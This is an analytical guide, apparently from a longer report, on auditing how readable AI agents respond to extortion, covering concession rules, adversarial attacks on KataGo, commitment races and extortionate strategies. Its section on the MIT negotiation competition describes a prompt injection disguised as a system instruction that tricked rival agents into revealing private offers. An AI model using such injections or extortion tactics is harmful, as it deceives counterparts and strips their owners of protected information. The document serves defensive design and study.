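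Several of Baumann's other factors change the threshold itself. If conceding makes others more likely to threaten the target, meeting a $10,000 demand costs it more than $10,000, so it should refuse some demands it would otherwise pay. If the target can pretend to comply while secretly sabotaging what the threatener wants, its concessions are worth less to her. It may also be able to misrepresent its values, so that she misjudges what would hurt it.

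Baumann also considers what happens when several extortionists threaten the same target. If the target's threshold is published, every reader may demand the full amount. The target can't meet every demand, and the extortionists it refuses may carry out their threats, so reading the threshold no longer prevents waste. Baumann tentatively doubts that such contests work well for extortionists, because more threats increase what the target loses by giving in and make a policy of always refusing more attractive.

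Baumann finds it unclear whether visible source code in general benefits the threatener or the target, since either might be the one to commit. In the calculation above, the threatener gains 34 because the target's rule is already to pay.

### Auditing a concession rule

An assessor can start by writing a formula for the most the agent will pay and listing every figure that goes into it. For example, an agent might pay any demand that is within its spending limit and no larger than the expected harm minus an allowance for the further threats that paying would attract. Suppose the agent puts the harm at 50, assumes that threateners carry out 90% of their threats, sets the allowance at 5, and has a spending limit of 60. The most it will pay is 0.9 × 50 − 5 = 40, which is within the spending limit, so someone who can read all four figures can extract 40.

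Next, the assessor hides one figure at a time and works out what the threatener would demand. This requires a range of values that the threatener would think possible for each hidden figure. In the table, she considers every value in the range equally likely, and carrying out the threat costs her 20.

| Hidden figure | Range she considers | Her best demand | Her estimate of the chance of payment |
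|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40 | 100% |
| Harm | 10 to 90 | 28 | 67% |
| Share of threats carried out | 50% to 100% | 20 | 100% |
| Allowance for further threats | 0 to 20 | 25 | 100% |
| Spending limit | 30 to 100 | 40 | 86% |

If the agent hides the harm, the share or the allowance, and its threshold could be anywhere between L and U, the threatener's best demand is (U − c)/2 or L, whichever is larger. When the share of threats carried out is hidden, the threshold could be anywhere from 20 to 45. Half of 45 − 20 is 12.5, which is less than 20, so she asks for 20 and is sure to get it. Hiding the share halves what the agent loses, and she never has to punish a refusal.

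A drawback of hiding the harm from the threatener is that some agents will refuse her demand and suffer the harm. She knows only that the threshold is between 4 and 76, so demanding 28 and risking refusal is worth more to her than a certain 4. An agent with a threshold of 40 will pay the 28, but an owner with many agents, each facing a different harm, should expect about a third of them to refuse.

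Hiding the spending limit doesn't lower the demand. The limit is probably above 40, so the threatener still asks for 40 and accepts a one-in-seven chance that the agent can't pay. An assessor who only counted the secret figures would miss this.

The assessor should then check whether someone who can run the agent could discover the hidden figures. If a copy of the agent contains them, the threatener can test a demand of 50 on it, then 25 or 75 depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. Seven trials are enough to find a threshold between 0 and 100 to the nearest whole number. If the agent looks up the harm in records that the copy can't reach, the threatener can learn the whole rule from the copy without learning the threshold. Whether to conceal a figure is a separate decision, since concealment also affects those who read the agent in order to cooperate with it.

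Finally, the assessor should find out whether the rule takes earlier payments into account. If the agent judges each demand separately and the threatener can repeat the threat after being paid, she can collect 40 each time, and the total can far exceed the 50 of harm that the agent was paying to avoid. A fixed allowance for further threats lowers each payment but doesn't stop her from returning. The agent needs a limit on its total payments across all demands, or a rule that makes threats unprofitable from the start.

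## Looking for inputs on which the agent gives way

An agent can have a sound concession rule and still give in when it shouldn't. The rule takes demands, harms and probabilities as inputs, but the agent receives a message, and some part of it has to work out those inputs from the message. In an agent built on a language model, training shapes that part. Training corrects how the model interprets the examples it covers, but does much less to correct how it interprets messages unlike any of them. A programmer who writes the rule by hand may also overlook some cases.

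Rare failures do little harm unless someone looks for them. Suppose an agent refuses extortion except on one message in 10,000. A threatener who gets ten attempts before the owner cuts her off has a 0.1% chance of finding an exception. If she can run a copy of the agent, she can try 30,000 messages in private, which gives her a 95% chance of finding at least one. That assumes she picks messages at random, and she will usually do better by varying the ones that come closest to working. The owner has no warning, because she sends only a message that has already worked on the copy.

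She also has to search only once. If the owner runs 1,000 copies of the agent and the message extracts 40 from each, finding it is worth up to 40,000 to her.

### The attacks on Go programs

The best-known search of this kind targeted KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go and far better than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) gave themselves what they call gray-box access, meaning they could run KataGo's neural network on any position but could not see its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of an agent has about this much access.

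The adversary was a second program, trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. Go programs look ahead by exploring possible continuations, and they normally assume that the opponent chooses moves the same way they do. The adversary instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It was trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one each time it was winning often enough.

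The first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then added a hand-written rule against premature passing to KataGo, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

The researchers repeated the attack on the patched program. This time the adversary learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which the adversary then captured. It won 95.7% of games against the patched KataGo and 97.3% against the original, although both versions searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to play much better than the best humans. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training this second adversary took about 14% as much computation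 as training KataGo.

Amateurs easily beat the adversary at Go. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring, so an owner can't rely on a drop in an agent's confidence as a warning. Enthusiasts and professionals had played against KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited either weakness.

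An attacker may not need a copy of the agent she wants to exploit. Without further training, the adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs. But one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy by studying its games. Playing without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a KataGo bot that strangers were running on a public server, and he won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. Hiding an agent therefore protects it less if it resembles one that anybody can download.

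### Attempts at repair

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began adding positions from the ring attack to its training. The old adversary soon stopped winning, but after more training it again won 47% of its games against a repaired version. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. One was nine rounds of training in which an adversary looked for attacks and KataGo learned to resist them. The other was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network from KataGo's.

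| Defence | Wins by attacks known beforehand | Wins by an adversary trained against the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Adding attack positions to training | 0% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | A few percent | 42% |
| A different kind of network | 2.5% | 78% |

The defending programs in the last column looked at 65,536 positions per move, and all three adversaries they faced used some version of the ring attack. Humans find the versions similar and about equally easy to stop, but a program that had learned to stop one often lost to the next.

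The repairs did make attacks harder. One adversary, trained from an early starting point against the program after its nine rounds, won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any attack they already knew took little computation. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. An owner's main difficulty is therefore finding the attacks before somebody else does.

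Image recognition researchers had already been through several such cycles, in which each defence stopped particular attacks and prompted new ones. *Position* (2025) concludes that an attacker needs only one undefended route.

More recent work on language models shows larger gains from training attacker and defender together. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), such training reduced the success rate of one attack that rewords requests from 45% to 7%, and of another from 49% to 10%. The success rate of a third attack, which uses the model's weights to guide its search, fell from 62% to 25%. These attacks were designed to elicit harmful answers, not concessions, but the results suggest that a reader who has the weights may keep an advantage over one who can only send messages.

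### Exact programs that surprise their designers

Experts mispredict even the proof-searching programs that Critch and colleagues study, which are a few lines long and follow exact rules, so the vagueness of neural networks may not fully explain these failures.

The program CUPOD, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", looks for a proof that its opponent will defect, searching up to a set length, and cooperates if it finds none. DUPOC searches in the same way for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and defects if it finds none. Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science students and faculty what DUPOC does against a copy of itself. Around 95% expected both searches to fail and both copies to defect. In fact, both cooperate if the length limit is large enough, whereas two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, even though CUPOD looks more generous.

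Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. Duclaux and colleagues have now proved that if both have the same limit, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, whatever the limit is. The argument takes four steps:

1. Swap the words "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in DUPOC's code, including in the statement it tries to prove. The result is CUPOD, and the same swap turns CUPOD into DUPOC.
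2. The proof system treats the two words symmetrically, since it contains nothing about payoffs. Swapping them throughout a valid proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length, so a search succeeds exactly when its mirror image does.
3. Swapping the words in both programs must therefore reverse both of their actions. But the swap only turns each program into the other, so the match is the same as before with the players' seats exchanged. That is possible only if the two programs play opposite actions.
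4. DUPOC cooperates only if it has proved that its opponent will cooperate, and the system proves only true statements. DUPOC therefore can't be the one that cooperates while the other defects, so CUPOD must be.

A high enough limit protects CUPOD from a program that always defects, but no limit protects it from DUPOC. DUPOC defects because its own search finds nothing, and CUPOD would have to prove within its limit that this search fails, which it can never do. A rival who reads CUPOD's code can work out that it will give way to DUPOC, even though nobody designed it to.

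Specialists make mistakes here too. Critch and colleagues set an exercise, which they marked as easy, about a program that defects if it can prove that its cooperation would be met with defection. They said that this program and one that always cooperates would both cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues proved that the first program defects. Since its opponent never defects, "if I cooperate, it will defect" can be true only if the program does not cooperate. A proof that the program defects would therefore establish this statement and make the program defect. By Löb's theorem, it follows that such a proof exists. Duclaux and colleagues checked their results with the proof language Lean, and designers of proof-based agents would be wise to do the same.

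### Prompt injection in the MIT competition

Agents that negotiate in ordinary language accept a far wider range of inputs. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes an online competition between such agents that researchers at MIT held in February 2025. The 278 participants, from more than 40 countries, wrote prompts for AI negotiators. In all, 451 agents took part in 180,098 negotiations. In the final round they bargained over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. Participants couldn't read each other's prompts, but they could test their own agents against each other in a sandbox before submitting one.

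Inject+Voss, one of the agents that claimed the most value for itself, used prompt injection: it put text in a message that the receiving model would treat as an instruction. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), the text looked like a system instruction. It asked the other agent to list its offers, from opening to final, and assured it that the answer would stay hidden. If the other agent later proposed anything worse than it had listed, Inject+Voss pushed back. The tactic exposed a threshold that the other side's designer had meant to keep private, which put Inject+Voss in much the same position as a threatener who has read the concession rule.

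People would probably recognise such a request as improper. Walsh explains in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that language models may comply because developers design them to follow instructions.

Pressure without the trick worked less well. One participant told an agent to win by ruthless tactics, and its counterparts walked away so often that it struggled to claim value. Inject+Voss did not win overall, because the competition's ranking counted the other agents' ratings and its ratings were in the bottom 12%. An extortionist who meets each target once has no reason to care about ratings. The agent that earned the most points in the rental and job negotiations had instructions to prepare thoroughly and hide its reasoning from the other side, and its counterparts gave it the second-highest ratings.

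Vaccaro and colleagues studied only one-off negotiations and didn't test such tactics systematically, so their results show that prompt injection can work but not how often. Some models give way without any trick. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* compared how language models played auctions, markets and similar games with the calculated equilibria. The models conceded too much, and opponents could move them with pressure or an extreme opening figure.

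### Searching before release

Before anyone else has a copy of an agent, its owner can search for inputs on which it gives way. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) freezes the agent, trains a second program to exploit it until that program stops improving, and reports how often the program succeeds.

Results against ordinary opponents are no substitute for this search. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), a study of a digital card game, found that agents closely matched against each other were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to beat them, though that figure comes from a single training run for each agent. Repeating the search as an agent develops also shows whether the agent is improving. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), an exploiter won about 1 unit per round from an early version of a program that plays Liar's Poker, but about 0.25 from later versions.

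An auditor looking for extortion should reward the exploiter for its own gain. If the reward is only the target's loss, the search will turn up attackers that ruin themselves along with the target. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports this problem in cooperative games, where an adversary could bring the score down to zero by refusing to do its part. Once the search ruled out such self-sabotage, it found a real weakness in one agent, which scored 240 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with the adversary. The agent expected its partner to move around it clockwise, so the two kept blocking each other. For threats, the reward can be the threatener's expected gain, q·d − (1 − q)·c.

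An attacker who searches for longer or in a different way may find failures that the owner's search missed. Methods that need less computation let the owner test more situations. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents one such method, MADRID, which looks for situations in which an agent fails and doesn't require training an adversary. The Go programs that resisted old attacks lost to new ones, so the owner also has to search again after every repair.

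### Narrowing what can trigger a concession

The owner can also reduce the number of inputs that affect the decision to concede. Suppose counterparts must submit demands on a form with three entries: the amount, the harm they threaten, and one of five types of deal. If the first two are whole numbers from 0 to 100, there are 51,005 possible forms. When ordinary code makes the decision, an auditor can run it on every form instead of guessing which ones might make the agent give way.

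The decision must also ignore most of what came before. Go allows at most a few hundred moves per turn, but KataGo's weaknesses were in long sequences of moves. If the agent's answer could depend on the last ten forms, there would be about 10⁴⁷ histories to check. The agent can still limit its total payments by keeping a running total. If that total is also a whole number from 0 to 100, there are about 5.2 million cases, which a computer can check one by one.

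A form doesn't stop a threatener from lying about the harm she can do, so someone has to verify what she enters. It also excludes honest partners whose offers don't fit it.

### Separating reading from deciding

Most counterparts will write ordinary messages, so the agent needs a component that reads them and fills in the form. A second component can then decide from the form without receiving the message.

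*AutoDojo* (2026) supports this kind of design. It tests defences against prompt injection by rewriting attacks until they get past whatever defence is in place. Filters that look for malicious text are weak because the attacker can always adapt to the latest one. The two defences that held up best, CaMeL and ROPE, instead restrict where an agent may get the details of each action it takes. A negotiating agent, for example, might have to take the account to be paid from the owner's records and never from a message. The component that talks to counterparts also doesn't need access to the agent's final offer, and without that access, a trick like Inject+Voss's can't extract the figure from it.

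A threatener with a copy can still search for wordings that lead the first component to record her threat as a trade. She can also read the second component to find which form makes it pay the most. The separation limits her to that amount, so the owner should set it no higher than they can afford to lose.

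## Checking whether a rival can commit first

Refusing extortion doesn't protect an agent from a threatener who binds herself before she learns that it will refuse. In the example of the demand for 40, the result depends on who has made a commitment and who knows about it.

| Who has made a commitment | Result | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | She would not carry out the threat, so the target ignores it | 0 | 0 |
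| Only the threatener, and the target knows | The target pays | 40 | −40 |
| Only the target, and the threatener knows | She makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| Both, without knowing about each other | The target refuses and she carries out the threat | −20 | −50 |

A commitment to refuse helps the target only if the threatener learns of it in time. Suppose she threatens every target except those she knows have committed. An uncommitted target pays 40. A committed target loses nothing if she reads its commitment before making her own, and loses 50 if she doesn't. Committing is therefore worthwhile if the chance that she reads the commitment in time is above 20%.

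The threatener also takes a gamble if she commits without checking whether her target already has. She needs more than a third of targets to pay, so the gamble is worth taking only if fewer than two-thirds have committed to refusing.

Which side counts as first depends on how much each had learned about the other when it fixed its own behaviour, and has little to do with the clock. Suppose a company announces on Monday that its agent will never pay, and on Tuesday a threatener who hasn't seen the announcement deploys a program that she can't recall. The result is the same as if both had acted at once. A rival can even go first before she has done anything, if the agent predicts that she will commit and adapts to the prediction. An assessor should find out when each side can read the other, and what it can still change at that point.

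### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that the advantage of going first could push capable agents to commit before they have thought enough. The argument is about consequentialists, which here means agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences. Such an agent gives no weight to how its situation came about, even if its options are bad only because somebody threatened it.

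A consequentialist agent will give in to a credible threat unless it expects that giving in would attract too many other threats. It will also threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. Kokotajlo calls these agents cowards and bullies. When two of them meet, the one that commits first can largely dictate what the other does, so each wants to commit as soon as possible. Both would do better if they both waited, because an agent that commits early knows less about the world and about what others have committed to.

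Kokotajlo argues that readability can add to the pressure to commit first when agents bargain without communicating, by predicting each other's decisions. If others can follow an agent's reasoning and act on it, the agent can't bluff, and a rival may commit while the agent is still thinking.

An obvious objection is that intelligent agents would foresee the disaster and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies that the race gives them a reason to commit early, perhaps before they are intelligent enough to choose well. Another possible objection is that brutal threats and destructive fights are fairly rare among people. But an AI could bind itself by changing its code, others might find its commitments easier to believe, and some AIs might be hard to retaliate against. Reputation might also restrain AIs less, for example if they don't expect to meet other powerful agents. And people do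 fight and threaten each other, especially where nobody keeps order.

Kokotajlo also considers the objection that an agent that rushes into commitments would fall for other bad arguments for haste, and so be too incompetent to do harm, but replies only that we shouldn't count on this. Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races are a big problem, and the argument depends on agents giving way to commitments they discover. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk, has replied that if agents refuse unfair demands with a carefully chosen probability, others gain nothing by committing first.

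Agents that only want to resist bullying can also end up fighting. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each commit to punishing bullies and meet years later. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. In its basic form, Nash's solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain.

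Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of computing power, and A could use all of it but B could use only 50. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their gains, which gives each 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the units in proportion to the most each could use, which gives A about 67 and B about 33. If A has bound itself to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to Nash's, they claim about 117 units between them. Each regards the other as a bully, and neither can back down. Binding an agent to refuse clear cases of extortion is therefore less risky than binding it to one theory of a fair share.

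A clash can also happen simply because commitments take time to verify. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Both may do so before either can verify what the other has done.

Suppose the two AIs split the resource equally if neither commits. If only one commits, the other accepts 40%, and if both commit, they fight and get nothing. Let r be the chance that the other AI commits during the delay. An AI that commits gets 60(1 − r) percent of the resource on average, and one that holds back gets 40r + 50(1 − r) percent. Committing is better only if r is below 20%. But if each AI is confident that the other will hold back, both commit and get nothing.

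Faster verification makes such accidents rarer. Suppose each AI picks a random moment in a 100-hour period to commit, but won't go ahead if it sees that the other already has. If verification takes five hours, there is about a 10% chance that the second AI commits before it can verify that the first has. If it takes one hour, the chance is about 2%.

### Extorting an agent that learns

If an agent learns from its payoffs, a rival can commit first by fixing her own behaviour and letting the agent adjust to it. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) showed how much she can gain this way in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In their version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

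They found that a player X can force the following relation between her average payoff, s_X, and her opponent's, s_Y:

s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P)

P is the payoff when both players defect, here 1, and χ, the extortion factor, is a number that X chooses. If χ is 3, X gains three times as much over the mutual-defection payoff as her opponent, whatever the opponent plays.

X needs to remember only the previous round. The table shows one strategy that enforces χ = 3. Gains are again relative to the mutual-defection payoff of 1.

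| Previous round | X's gain minus three times her opponent's | Probability that X cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 3 × 2 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| Only X cooperated | −1 − 3 × 4 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 4 − 3 × (−1) = 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 − 3 × 0 = 0 | 0 |

Press and Dyson prove the relation with determinants, but there is a shorter argument from the table. To set her probability of cooperating next, X takes her last move, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, and adds 1/26 of the number in the middle column. Over a long game these adjustments must average zero, because the share of rounds in which she cooperates can't rise or fall forever. The middle column must therefore average zero too, so her average gain is three times her opponent's.

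If the opponent always cooperates, X cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and defects in the rest. X averages about 3.73 and the opponent about 1.91. If the opponent always defects, both end up with 1. The opponent therefore does best by cooperating fully, even though X gets most of the benefit.

An agent that learns by trying small changes and keeping those that raise its score will tend to discover this. Press and Dyson simulated such learners against a strategy with χ = 5. Every learner ended up cooperating fully, scoring about 1.59 to the extortioner's 3.94, though they did not prove that this always happens. A longer memory doesn't help the learner, because against an opponent who looks only at the previous round, any strategy that uses a longer history gives the same average result as some strategy that doesn't.

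X can't raise χ without limit. As χ grows, her best payoff approaches 4.33 and her opponent's falls towards 1, leaving the opponent almost no reason to cooperate.

An opponent who realises that X could change her strategy can also refuse to cooperate, reducing both players' scores, in the hope that she will lower χ. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, where one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. But they note that if X has fixed her strategy and is no longer responding to her opponent, refusing to cooperate won't make her lower χ.

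"Extortion" is a slightly misleading name for these strategies. The opponent ends up with 1.91, more than the 1 it would get if nobody cooperated, so X is more like a hard bargainer than someone making threats. But hard bargainers and people who make threats both profit from an agent that adapts to whatever they have committed to.

Garcia Segura and colleagues trained a language model to shape its opponent's learning, and it earned more than any strategy of Press and Dyson's kind could have in their game. Such a strategy has to keep rewarding cooperation, whereas the shaper eventually almost stopped doing so. The shaper did about equally well against opponents that began by cooperating roughly 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. An ordinary learner given a summary of the moves so far did not do as well, so the shaper's extra information doesn't explain its success. An assessor should find out how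 often an agent updates, and whether a rival could keep her own behaviour steady for longer than the time between updates.

### How people respond to extortion

People are harder to extort than these learners. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 students each play 60 rounds against a computer program, without telling them what they were playing against or how long the game would last. Thirty faced extortionate programs. The other thirty faced generous ones, which also rewarded cooperation but were not designed to earn more than their opponents. In both groups, students would have earned the most by cooperating in every round.

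| | Extortionate programs | Generous programs |
|---|---|---|
| Students' cooperation, all rounds | 34.2% | 67.7% |
| Students' cooperation, first ten rounds | 30.3% | 53.0% |
| Students' cooperation, last ten rounds | 39.7% | 76.0% |
| Students who never cooperated in the last ten rounds | A third | 1 in 30 |

The extortionate programs earned more than the students who played them, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. Students gave up money to resist extortion. A student who cooperated 10% less with the more extortionate program lost about 1.1 cents per round, while the program lost 2.9 cents. More than half the students said afterwards that concern for equality had affected their decisions.

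The students may also have hoped to change their opponent's behaviour, since they didn't know it was a program with a fixed strategy. Hilbe and colleagues can't rule out that some students needed more time to learn, but this wouldn't explain why students cooperated so much more with generous programs that were just as complicated.

In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, people who behaved like extortioners beat their human partners but earned less than generous players, until the experimenters added a €10 bonus for being competitive. Their partners punished them by defecting, but the extortioners didn't become more cooperative as the game went on. An agent that refuses an unfair share may therefore make extortion unprofitable without stopping it, particularly if someone else rewards the extortioner for winning.

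D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people try to extort each other but succeed only in games where extortion is part of an equilibrium. In the other games, cooperation broke down. Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, showed that extortionate strategies in a population evolve into less coercive ones. When two such extortioners meet, they get only the payoff for mutual defection, unless they can recognise each other and cooperate.

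None of this protects an AI agent trained only to raise its own payoff. The students who held out were willing to lose money rather than accept unfairness, and a designer who wants an agent to do the same has to build in that willingness.

### Extortion by promised reward

A threatener needs a way to bind herself that her target can check. Smart contracts, blockchain programs that pay automatically when set conditions are met, can provide one. *Non-coercive extortion in game theory* (Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues, 2025) shows that an extortioner could use such a commitment without threatening to damage anything, by promising to reward somebody else for doing what hurts the target.

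In their example, a target and its partner each choose between two actions. The target's payoff comes first.

| | Partner plays Left | Partner plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Target plays Top | 4, 4 | 8, 6 |
| Target plays Bottom | 6, 8 | 10, 10 |

Without interference, the target and its partner play Bottom and Right, and each gets 10. An outsider demands 2 from the target and says that if it refuses, she will pay the partner 3 whenever the partner plays Left. Left would then give the partner 11 instead of 10, so the partner would switch and the target would get 6. If the target pays, it keeps 8. The outsider could demand anything below 4, and she has to promise the partner only slightly more than 2.

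This has all the features of extortion, although Ramírez and colleagues call it non-coercive because it relies on a reward. The outsider would not otherwise pay the partner, paying would cost her 3, and the target would end up 4 worse off than if she had never appeared. If she demands 2, she needs the target to concede more than 60% of the time, by the same formula as for any other threat. If she demands almost 4 and promises just over 2, the target only needs to concede a little more than a third of the time.

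The outsider can also extort the target by offering to pay it. Suppose that when the target plays Top, the partner gets 6 from Left and 4 from Right, and everything else stays the same. The outsider again demands 2, but now says that if the target refuses, she will pay the target itself 3 whenever it plays Top. With this bonus, Top is worth 1 more to the target than Bottom, whatever the partner does. The partner expects the target to play Top and responds with Left. The target then gets 7 including the bonus, less than the 8 it would have kept by meeting the demand.

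This works only because the partner expects the target to choose whichever action pays more. If the partner could see that the target would play Bottom regardless, it would play Right and the target would keep its 10.

Ramírez and colleagues classified all games in which two players have two actions each by how each player ranks the four outcomes. They found that 56.25% are open to extortion through a reward to the other player, and about 17% through a reward to the target itself. The vulnerable games have a single equilibrium in which at least one player gets its best possible outcome. These figures don't measure how often such extortion would succeed in practice, where the extortioner may not know everyone's payoffs.

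An assessor should identify whose cooperation an agent depends on and how small a reward would persuade them to withdraw it. A filter that looks for announcements of harm may miss demands backed by such rewards, because they mention only the rewards. The agent should instead compare what would happen if it refused with what would have happened without the demand.

### Delaying commitments

Removing the ability to make commitments would prevent some extortion, but also useful agreements. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes credible commitments as dual-use. An AI system could become more trustworthy by binding itself to erase private information that others reveal to it, but the same ability could enable extortion and make a dangerous decision irreversible.

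A compulsory delay is less drastic. Agents would register their commitments on a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, and could withdraw them during a fixed period before they became binding. Suppose two drivers in a game of Chicken both register a commitment to go straight, one a second after the other. They would crash without a delay, but a delay gives them time to discover the conflict and lets the second driver register a decision to withdraw unless the first does.

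The system needs two further rules to prevent new races. Only the later party may make its final decision depend on the earlier party's, so both know who is expected to give way. Final decisions must also stay sealed until the delay is over. Otherwise each driver would hurry to announce that she wouldn't withdraw.

Such a system would prevent a clash between threatener and target, but it might not prevent extortion. If the threatener registers her threat at noon and the target registers its refusal a minute later, the target is expected to withdraw its refusal and pay 40. Compared with a clash, this leaves the target 10 better off and the threatener 60 better off. Because the order of registration determines who gives way, a target's owner should register a general refusal before any threatener appears, although a threatener could also register a general threat early.

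The system would also have to be the only practical way to commit. A threatener could avoid the delay if she could hand control to a program outside the system and prove that she had done so. She might also announce her final decision and have a trusted intermediary submit it under seal, which would make the decision credible too soon.

### Commitments that give way

Agents could instead make commitments that they drop if they discover an incompatible one. In the example of the two AIs, each would demand 60% unless it verified that the other had locked in a conflicting demand. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that a rival who knows about this exception can exploit it by demanding more. If the agent yields to any prior claim, a rival who locks in 90% leaves it with 10%. Each AI may foresee this and keep its commitment unconditional, which brings back the original danger of incompatible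 commitments.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that an agent doesn't need to rush to commit. It can take its time as long as it makes its own commitment before reading the other side's, because a threat can't influence the agent's choice until the agent learns of it.

Two agents that commit without looking may still make conflicting claims, so the post suggests punishments that grow with the overlap. Suppose each claims 51% of a pie. Each agent first cuts the other's share to 49%, the amount its own claim left over, then destroys another half a percentage point of that share for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%. If both claimed 60%, the same rule would leave each with 20%, a heavy loss but better than a fight that destroys everything. Without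 the extra punishment, an agent would lose nothing by claiming too much, because it would still get the share the other had left for it.

The author later found what may be a fatal flaw. If many agents make an exception for rivals who bound themselves before knowing about the exception, committing in ignorance becomes advantageous again, and the race to commit first may return. An agent has a reason to add the exception, because it avoids fighting someone who can no longer back down. Adding it also seems safe, because a rival who has read the exception can't benefit from it. The author also became less sure that an agent could think about what to commit to without picturing the other side accurately enough to be influenced by it.

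A readable agent with this exception would also have to find out what its rival knew when she committed. A threatener who had read the exception would have good reason to pretend that she hadn't. Unless the agent can check, its designer should assume that she knew. The agent will then sometimes refuse a threatener who really didn't know when she committed, and lose 50 instead of 40.

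## Choosing how the agent answers threats

An agent that others can read needs a rule for answering threats that still works after a threatener has read it. It could concede whenever refusing would leave it worse off, never concede, or concede with a probability low enough that threateners don't expect to gain. We can test these rules on a threatener who demands 40 and, if the agent refuses, does it 50 of harm and loses 20 herself.

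### Three rules for one threat

Conceding to a threat whenever refusing would be worse sounds sensible, and people give AI agents this rule. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* uses a default prompt with instructions to ignore silly or non-credible threats but to "ALWAYS give in to highly effective threats".

A target that concedes at random has to keep its probability of conceding below c/(c + d), where d is the amount demanded and c is what the threatener loses by carrying out the threat. Here the bound is one third, so the designer could choose 30%.

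| Rule | Threatener's average gain from threatening | Target's average loss if she threatens | What she does after reading the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concede whenever it is cheaper | 40 | 40 | Threatens, and raises the demand to 49 |
| Concede 30% of the time | −2 | 47 | Makes no threat |
| Never concede | −20 | 50 | Makes no threat |

The target loses nothing under either of the last two rules if the threatener reads the rule and can still walk away. The results differ only if she threatens anyway, perhaps because she misread the rule or had already committed herself. Conceding then reduces the target's loss by 10, so conceding 30% of the time reduces it by 3 on average.

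The saving is small because the demand is nearly as large as the harm. If the harm were 1,000, a target that never concedes would lose 1,000, and one that concedes 30% of the time would lose 712 on average. If the threatener also lost 360 instead of 20 by carrying out the threat, the bound would rise to 90%. A target could then concede 89% of the time, losing about 146 on average, and the threatener would still lose by threatening it. Conceding at random is therefore most useful when carrying out the threat would badly hurt both sides.

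It has a drawback if the threatener can't tell targets apart. Suppose she threatens everyone she meets, and some targets always pay while the rest follow a careful rule.

| How often careful targets concede | Their average loss if threatened | Share of always-paying targets above which threatening everyone is profitable |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 50 | 33% |
| 10% | 49 | 26% |
| 20% | 48 | 17% |
| 30% | 47 | 5% |

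At 30%, the threatener loses only 2 on each careful target, and a few easy victims make up for that. In this example, a designer who worries about indiscriminate threats should prefer an agent that never concedes, since the target loses only 3 more when threatened. A threatener who can read her targets threatens the ones that always pay and leaves the careful ones alone, so readability protects only the careful targets.

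### Unfair demands and Chicken

Yudkowsky's reply to the commitment races problem applies the same idea to bargaining. Suppose one agent proposes how to divide 10, and the other can accept or reject the offer. If it rejects, both get nothing. A fair division gives each agent 5. If the second agent accepts any offer, a proposer who has read its code will keep 9. If it rejects every offer below 5, the proposer has no reason to ask for more than 5. But the second agent then gets nothing when a proposer sincerely believes that she deserves 6 and offers it 4.

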